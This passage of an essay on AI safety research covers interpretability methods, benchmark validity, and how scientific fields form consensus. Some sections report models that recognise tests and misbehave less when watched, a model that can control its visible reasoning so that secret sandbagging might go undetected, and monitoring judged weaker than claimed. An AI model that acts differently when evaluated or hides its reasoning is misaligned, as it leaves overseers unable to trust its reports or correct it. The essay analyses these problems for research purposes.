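where α sets the strength of the change. The model then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. The researchers had derived the best direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better, despite all the effort that had gone into them. The Google DeepMind team acknowledges a difficulty with experiments of this kind, which is that an intervention may change behaviour through side effects as well as by suppressing recognition of the test.

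Leo Gao, an OpenAI interpretability researcher giving his personal opinion, defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compared understanding a network to using a debugger, which lets programmers look inside a running program. Programmers without one have to guess at the fault from a few printed messages, and when they start using one they often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also argued that people who understand why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because AGI will probably be very different from current models.

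Gao thought this kind of research was making measurable progress. In 2022 researchers explained how a small language model works out who receives something in a sentence, as when it completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit they found had more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels. By late 2025 Gao's team could explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and their circuits passed a slightly stricter test.

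Gao's comparison is weaker than it looks because it covered different behaviours in different models, and his team had trained the new models specifically to be easy to interpret. Speech recognition teams, by contrast, could show that they had improved on the same recordings. Gao also reported that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest measures his field had devised. Researchers therefore use weaker measures, and they have little incentive to adopt stricter ones if their results would then look no better than earlier work.

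A commenter replied that nobody could fully understand a system that had absorbed so much detail about the world. If Gao would settle for partial understanding, the commenter saw little reason to call his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic. But the commenter liked most of the projects Gao described and wanted people to continue them. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* similarly argues that each side is right about something important but missing something.

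The pragmatic approach also has a drawback. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful, especially before developing them. Another critic worried that researchers who judge everything by scores on practical tasks will stop asking whether they have learned anything about the model. The Google DeepMind team answers that a task can test understanding directly. In one experiment, for example, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. Success would be hard to explain without some insight into the model.

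### From activity to parameters

Sharkey hoped that the next wave would come from parameter decomposition. SAEs break a network's activations into parts, while parameter decomposition breaks up its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine what the network computes. Shai objected that this sounded like the second wave with "parameters" in place of "activations". Sharkey replied that it kept most of the earlier ideas because he had designed it to solve their problems, and that it was not yet a new wave.

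A network stores most of its parameters in matrices. The method writes each matrix, W, as a sum of very simple ones:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + … .

Each term, called a subcomponent, responds to one pattern in the network's activity, V, and adds another pattern, U, to the output. The subcomponents, plus a small correction, must add up to the original matrix, and the network should need only a few of them for any particular input. The strictest requirement is that researchers can remove any combination of the others without changing the result.

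This requirement should keep the method from splitting one real mechanism into many narrow copies. Suppose it made ten copies and labeled only one as necessary for each input. Researchers could then leave the other nine active, but the output would be far too large, so training discourages the split.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to a whole language model for the first time, though a small one with 67 million parameters. According to the online version of the paper, the method used 9,972 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 mattered at any point in a text. When the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed about the same. The SAE-like methods they also tested kept adding narrower features as their dictionaries grew. On this evidence, the new method has solved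 one of the second wave's anomalies, at least in small models.

The researchers also found a reason to distrust some earlier work. Given "The princess lost", their model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. Six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895, but those six don't fully explain the prediction. When the researchers searched for the most damaging way to leave in parts of the supposedly irrelevant subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A fuller explanation needed 150 subcomponents, and even then the same kind of search reduced the probability to 0.443. In their announcement of the paper, the researchers suggested that most other methods for finding circuits may have similar weaknesses. If so, later researchers will have to recheck many published circuits before building on them.

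Their own method is not very robust either. It withstood about 20 steps of this adversarial search but failed badly after 160. It also partly fails the test Regnault applied to thermometers, that instruments of the same type should agree. When the researchers ran the method twice on the same model from different random starting points, the closest matches between the two sets of subcomponents had an average similarity of only about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical directions. Such differences don't necessarily indicate a flaw in the method, but someone who studied a single subcomponent could not assume that a second run would find it again.

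In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation the method needs by looking only for the parts of a network that process chosen inputs. They extracted the parts that handle CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, using about 7 per cent of the computation needed for the full decomposition. In a somewhat larger model, they found the parts that complete two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They then swapped the outputs of two pairs of subcomponents. As they had predicted, the model produced "pd" after numpy and "np" after pandas, and its behaviour on most other text hardly changed. This is good evidence that they found the right mechanism, because the method was not trained to make such swaps possible.

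But they chose an easy case, and even their largest model was tiny by current standards. They estimated that a full decomposition of a leading model would need to be several orders of magnitude larger. The announcement of the earlier paper, which Sharkey also worked on, had called the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about. One reader doubted that the approach would find the most important mechanisms, because a mechanism for deception might be active almost all the time in a deceptive model. One of the researchers replied that the method could find mechanisms that were always active, but would have trouble separating several in the same layer.

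By late 2026 parameter decomposition had produced some impressive results, mostly from Sharkey and his collaborators. Research on SAEs also continued, but *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) still described it as unresolved how far their latents explain what a model does. A latent may predict whether a review is positive, or let researchers make a model's writing more positive, without being what the model uses to classify the review, so each of these claims needs its own test. Interpretability researchers have passed on problems and methods quite successfully, but they have few findings about large models that everyone would accept.

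### What the scores measure

Researchers who test AI systems can compare scores without understanding how a model works, which seems to make their job easier. But, as with word error rates, a score is useful only if the test has construct validity. This is a stronger requirement than reliability, because a test can give the same result every time and still leave out much of what it is supposed to cover (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

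Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks, or standard tests, for language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six major conferences, mostly from 2018 to 2024, and used keywords, an AI model and human judgement to select 445 that introduced a benchmark. Then 29 experts answered questions about how each benchmark worked.

About 78 per cent of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. This was often true of alignment benchmarks, because people disagree about what words like "harmlessness" mean. Only 53 per cent of the papers gave any evidence of construct validity. At least 27 per cent used some questions because they were easy to obtain, which can bias a test. For example, mathematics exams that students sit without calculators use convenient numbers, so a model's score on them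 may not predict how well it handles awkward numbers.

Just 16 per cent of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results. Suppose one model answers 80 per cent of 200 questions correctly and another answers 84 per cent. The typical error in the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200) ≈ 0.038,

or nearly 4 percentage points, so the second model may simply have been lucky. The review has uncertainties of its own. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, so the exact percentages should not be taken too seriously.

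Safety tests have further problems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) examined about 210 of them and found that 89 per cent used a fixed set of data and 68 per cent tested only single exchanges with a model. Someone who uses a chatbot for hours, or lets an agent work unsupervised for a day, may encounter problems that no single exchange would reveal. *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) argues that reliable safety tests are especially hard to make, partly because the right answer depends more on values and circumstances than it does in a test of arithmetic. The right answer to a question about drug doses, for example, may depend on whether the person asking is a nurse.

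Different thermometers could agree because temperature is one property, but nobody has shown that safety is one property. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) discusses HELM Safety, which averages a model's results on five benchmarks into a single score that people commonly read as a measure of how safe the model is. If a model improved on one benchmark and got worse on another, its average could stay the same although its behaviour had changed a great deal. The paper therefore begins with the narrower question of whether a tendency to refuse harmful requests exists as a single property, and whether that property alone explains models' answers to HarmBench, a collection of such requests that Smith and colleagues also used.

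### Models that recognise a test

Thermometer makers could also rely on water boiling the same way whether or not anyone was measuring it, but an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Leike had cited Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 as the model from which one kind of misbehaviour almost disappeared in tests. After researchers weakened the model's recognition of tests, misbehaviour appeared at a rate of 8 per cent. The two results may come from different tests, but they make it risky to interpret a very low rate of misbehaviour as good alignment.

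A little arithmetic shows why scores from different models may not be comparable. Suppose a model recognises a proportion q of its tests and always behaves well in those. If it misbehaves at a rate m in the rest, the rate that researchers observe is

(1 − q)m.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of its tests, recognises half of them as tests, and never misbehaves in those. It then misbehaves in 4 per cent of the tests it does not recognise. If a later model also scores 2 per cent but recognises four fifths of its tests, that rate is 10 per cent. The two models have the same score, although the later one is considerably worse. Real models do not behave this simply, and researchers can only estimate the share of tests a model recognises.

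This problem became more pressing in 2026. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that September. According to Transformer, Apollo concluded that the model recognised tests so often that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. OpenAI added a similar warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its report on the model's abilities and risks, a few days after publishing it, and said that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

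### When a model's reasoning is a poor guide

Many advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works only if the reasoning remains a reasonably accurate guide to what the model does. The outlet Transformer reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was much harder to monitor than before, and that the model could control what it wrote there. It also quotes OpenAI's warning in the system card that if the model secretly tried to underperform, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

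Counting the misbehaviour mentioned in a model's reasoning can therefore be misleading. Suppose a model takes 100 improper shortcuts and its reasoning mentions 60 of them. If a later version takes 90 and its reasoning mentions only 20, the count falls by two thirds although the number of shortcuts has fallen by only 10%. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives a similar example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions. It could do very well on its designers' test and still miss strategic deception.

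Outside reviewers face all these problems at once when they assess a company's overall claim that its models are safe. In October 2026 METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

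## Does early consensus help or harm a young field?

Governments have to make decisions before experts settle arguments like the one between METR and Anthropic. Some researchers therefore want AI scientists to work towards consensus deliberately instead of waiting for it to emerge. Others worry that a young field will stop looking for better ideas if it agrees too soon.

### The case for agreeing early

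Agreement on methods helps people build on one another's work. Delbrück's colleagues could not easily compare their results until they agreed to study the same seven viruses. Agreement also makes teaching easier. A summer course can train hundreds of people to count plaques, but such a course is hard to design when teachers disagree about which techniques are worth learning. If each AI safety fellowship teaches its founders' assumptions, the fellowships will only train new members of the field's existing schools of thought.

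Lawmakers need agreement more urgently. The EU's AI Act requires companies to test the riskiest general-purpose models with methods that reflect the state of the art, but researchers have not agreed on what those methods are. President Biden's executive order on AI required developers to report the results of certain safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Some researchers support such thresholds, some think computation is a poor guide to risk, and some would use it only alongside other measures.

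Both examples come from *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025). Researchers already produce plenty of evidence (the NeurIPS conference received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025), and the International AI Safety Report summarises much of it. But Bommasani knew of no established process for getting scientists to agree on what the evidence implies. He proposes that NeurIPS start with small trials, such as a year-round working group, a track for papers that reconcile conflicting findings, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference.

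Bommasani takes as a model the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose authors try to reach agreement through discussion rather than voting. When they can't agree, they express their uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities, and they may describe rival interpretations. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

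Bommasani argues that this can work despite how much AI researchers disagree, because climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and people who expect different outcomes can still agree on what to measure or how to reduce their uncertainty. Cavendish and De Luc, for example, accepted the steam method without agreeing on why it worked. Industry influence may be a harder problem, because NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in AI policy. Bommasani thinks rules on conflicts of interest can manage this.

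Bommasani also acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC may play down more extreme possibilities because its contributors can agree most easily on expected outcomes with numerical estimates. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a search for consensus might produce very little on the dangers that brought many people into AI safety.

### Reporting a disagreement

Experts can also help governments by explaining exactly where they disagree. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. It made no policy recommendations, but reported that experts were still divided over whether people might lose control of AI systems.

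They trace the dispute to three questions: whether AI systems will become capable of undermining human control, whether they will tend to use those capabilities harmfully, and whether people will deploy them where they could do so. One sceptic may think AI will never be capable enough, while another expects monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time, so different evidence would change their minds. Averaging expert opinion would hide such differences. If half of a group put the probability of a disaster at 1 per cent and the other half at 19 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, which nobody in the group believes.

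But Bengio and colleagues do not estimate how many experts take each side on loss of control, so a minister cannot tell whether most experts are sceptical or only a few. A process this large is also slow. The 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By the end of 2026, agents often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

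The United Nations has since created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of forty experts whose mandate includes documenting both agreement and disagreement. The central warning of its *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had smoothed over its members' differences, saying only that "no member endorses every point". They asked the panel to present the competing views and the basis for each. They also questioned its emphasis on catastrophic risk, so they have a preference about which views it should have shown. But readers who worry about catastrophe would also benefit from seeing the competing views and the basis for each.

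### Why a community may need its minority

Even a justified consensus can do harm if everyone then works on the same thing. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, illustrated this with an imaginary day in 1787. In the morning, the evidence gives the old theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston a rating of 0.51, and Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry 0.49. At noon Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures, and as the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides. Each chemist has followed the evidence, but a difference of only 0.02 has put the whole community to work on one theory in the morning and the other in the afternoon.

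Kitcher also gives the real example of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, apparently rigorous calculations showed that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. Most geologists rejected Alfred Wegener's theory, but a few, notably Alexander du Toit, went on developing it. Geologists now accept that the continents move. Du Toit may have been unreasonable to persist, but his profession benefited from his persistence.

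An invented example shows how much a minority can be worth. Suppose 30 researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem, and at most one approach can succeed. If n people work on the first and m on the second, the chances of success are

0.6n/(n + 10) and 0.3m/(m + 10).

With equal numbers of people, the first approach is always twice as likely to succeed as the second. If all 30 researchers choose it, their chance of solving the problem is 0.6 × 30/40, or 0.45. If 19 work on the first and 11 on the second, the chance is

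0.6 × 19/29 + 0.3 × 11/21 ≈ 0.39 + 0.16 = 0.55.

The split is better because each extra person on an approach adds less than the one before. The thirtieth person on the first approach adds less than 1 percentage point, while the first person on the second approach adds almost 3.

Researchers who ask only which approach is better will all choose the first. Kitcher suggested that a community of selfish researchers might do better. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone working on the successful approach is equally likely to win it. If all 30 work on the first approach, each has a 1.5 per cent chance of winning. Someone who switches to the second approach alone has a 2.7 per cent chance. Others will follow until about 23 are on the first approach and 7 are on the second. The community's chance of success is then 54 per cent, almost as good as with the best possible split.

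This doesn't work if an approach is hopeless until several people take it up, because nobody gains by switching alone. Kitcher thought the heads of large laboratories could solve this problem by moving a whole team at once. A funder could do the same.

### Short deadlines

Many people in AI safety think they have only a few years before AI becomes dangerously powerful. A deadline can be a reason to concentrate on one approach, because each approach may need more people to get anywhere in time. If the 10 in both formulas becomes 80, putting all 30 researchers on the first approach gives a success rate of 0.16, and no split does better. An even split gives 0.14.

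Kitcher reached a similar conclusion about rival theories. Let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities that each theory is true, with q₁ the larger, and let p be the chance that researchers can solve the true theory's remaining problems. If everyone works on one theory from the start, the community gains u₁ if it is true and loses u₁ if it is false. If people try both and settle the question later, it gains a smaller amount, u₂. With enough people to give both theories a fair trial, dividing them is better when

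pu₂ > (q₁ − q₂)u₁.

If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and p is 0.8, dividing is better as long as u₂ is more than a quarter of u₁. But an answer that comes after the AI systems it concerns may be worth almost nothing, in which case backing the favourite is better.

The right-hand side of the formula also shrinks as the two theories become more evenly matched, and it is zero if nobody can tell which is more likely to be true. A deadline therefore strengthens the case for concentrating only when researchers have good reason to prefer one approach. Wentworth and Leike both think time may be short, but they would choose very different approaches.

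### Whether researchers can share too much

Kitcher assumes that researchers already know how promising each approach is. Zollman (2007) used a computer model to study researchers who have to learn this from experiments. He found, surprisingly, that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's findings.

The model works like a group of doctors choosing between two drugs. The old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the doctors know only that its success rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates their opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they talk to. If they all come to prefer the old drug, they stop collecting data on the new one and never discover that it is better.

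This can happen through ordinary bad luck. When the new drug succeeds s times and fails f times, a doctor should multiply the odds that it is better by

(0.501/0.499)^(s − f).

Suppose ten doctors are using the new drug, and each is 55 per cent confident that it is better. If it is, they would expect 5,010 successes in 10,000 patients, but 4,960 would not be unusual. That result would multiply the odds that the drug is better by about 0.73 and reduce their confidence to 47 per cent. If all ten see all the results, they will go back to the old drug for good. If each sees only the results of two neighbours, some will probably see better figures and keep using the new drug, and their later results may persuade the others. In Zollman's simulations, sparsely connected groups took longer to agree but were more often right.

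Zollman (2009) applied the idea to stomach ulcers. In the mid-twentieth century, a large study by Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, suggested that no bacteria lived in the human stomach. On the usual account, this study was the main reason researchers gave up the hypothesis that bacteria cause ulcers, which later turned out to be right in most cases. This account fits the model well, perhaps too well, and *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) re-examines it by analysing texts from the period.

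Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, ran the simulations with a much wider range of parameter values. With ten researchers, the advantage of sparse communication disappeared once the better option worked at least 52.5 per cent of the time. The advantage was also very small in large groups. When 100 researchers all shared their results, they reached the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and took 20 rounds on average. When each communicated with only two neighbours, they were right every time but took 1,977 rounds, a hundredfold delay that few communities would accept to avoid an error rate of less than 1 per cent.

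Sparse communication therefore helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that there are few researchers, little data and nearly equal options. Even then, Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies than withholding data. Some researchers can keep testing the less popular option, or the community can require more evidence before it abandons an idea. Both remedies preserve variety for a while, and temporary variety helped in all the models they discuss. They also cite models in which open communication works better, including one where some participants only want to win others over to their view. That model may be relevant to AI safety, where companies produce much of the evidence about their own products.

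A community can also lose variety by copying success too eagerly. In the models in *Better than Best*, researchers who always adopt the best available solution may settle on a mediocre one, while those who adopt any solution better than their own explore for longer. A leaderboard encourages people to copy the leader. But Wu and O'Connor (2023) warn in *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* that the mechanisms that preserve variety can stop a community from quickly accepting a theory that works.

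AI safety seems to fit the conditions for Zollman's result fairly well, since many of its approaches have few researchers and little data. But the models behind it are very simple, and they assume that an experiment on the better option will tend to favour it. Nobody can yet test an alignment method on a superintelligence, and tests on weaker systems might favour the wrong method. If so, sharing more or fewer results would not correct the mistake.

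### Measuring consensus from citations

Researchers can misjudge how much their field agrees. In *The Temporal Structure of Scientific Consensus Formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman used citations to measure agreement without judging the science themselves. They reasoned that when researchers disagree about a claim, papers fall into groups, with most citations staying within each group. Once researchers accept the claim as fact, they cite work from all the groups, and the divisions matter less.

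Shwed and Bearman measured this with modularity, which compares the share of citations that stay inside the camps with the share that would do so by chance. With two camps of equal size, the formula reduces to

Q = share of citations inside the camps − ½.

If nobody cites the other camp, Q is 0.5. If a tenth of the citations cross over, Q is 0.4, and if half do, it is 0 and the division has disappeared. In practice, an algorithm finds the camps, and researchers repeat the calculation for successive periods. One of Shwed and Bearman's test cases was the claim that smoking causes cancer. As scientists came to accept it, the divisions in the literature mattered less to the network's structure.

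The method would work best in AI safety for a single, well-defined claim, such as that models behave better when they recognise a test. It would work less well for a broad question like whether alignment is solvable, because people may cite the same papers while meaning different things by "alignment". It would also have to include forum posts, whose writers often respond to one another without formal citations. A low score would not show that the researchers were right, since the camps could also have disappeared because the dissenters left the field.

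### Agreeing on what counts as progress

Two members of the team that runs LessWrong have discussed whether the website could help alignment researchers reach better agreement. One of them had once thought the field should aim to acquire a paradigm, but he now preferred a field that could create a paradigm, notice when it was failing and replace it. He thought researchers needed to get better at agreeing on what counts as progress to make this possible, or their efforts would not accumulate. He suggested improving the site's voting system, starting a journal that selects important work, and paying for reviews that take 10 to 15 hours each.

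His colleague was wary of anything that turned the community's opinions into a visible score, because people would try to raise their scores and others would follow the ranking when they might otherwise have made up their own minds. The first speaker replied that researchers always depend on one another's judgement, whether or not anyone writes it down. Both have a point, but a visible score is more dangerous in alignment than in engineering, where failures are easier to see.

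One useful test, proposed by a reader, is to list older results now regarded as progress and check how highly people rated them when they first appeared. If early ratings were a poor guide, the community should be cautious about its current favourites. Because the test compares early opinion with later opinion, it would work best for results that people have since put to use.

Another writer on alignment suggested that researchers try to agree on whether a given approach would help align a very capable system if it succeeded, even if they disagree about which approach is most promising. This would expose weak assumptions without pushing everyone into the same project.

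Funding can produce conformity even when researchers disagree. In the conference count, 120 safety papers credit Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, while 10 credit the Long-Term Future Fund, the next most frequently credited charitable funder. If the staff of one dominant funder prefer an approach, many people have a reason to adopt it. But such a funder could also pay for Kitcher's minority, including a whole team where one person would achieve nothing. The 120 papers are only about 5 per cent of the safety papers in the count, so most of this research does not visibly depend on one charity. The funder's influence may be greater in non-profits and training programmes whose work seldom reaches these conferences.

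AI tools are making all of this harder, because people can now write papers faster than their colleagues can judge them. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. arXiv said that monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026) that submissions rose to 42,152 in October.

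These figures cover many sciences, and AI safety's share is still manageable. Reviewing each of the 999 safety papers from the 2026 conferences once, at 10 to 15 hours per review, would take about 10,000 to 15,000 hours, or six to eight people working full time for a year. The field might struggle to find enough qualified reviewers, though, and the total leaves out preprints and forum posts. If the number of papers keeps growing, readers will rely more on shortcuts such as a famous author, a high vote count or an AI summary. If most of them use the same few AI models to decide what to read, they may all overlook the same good idea, as Zollman's doctors did when they all saw the same unlucky results.
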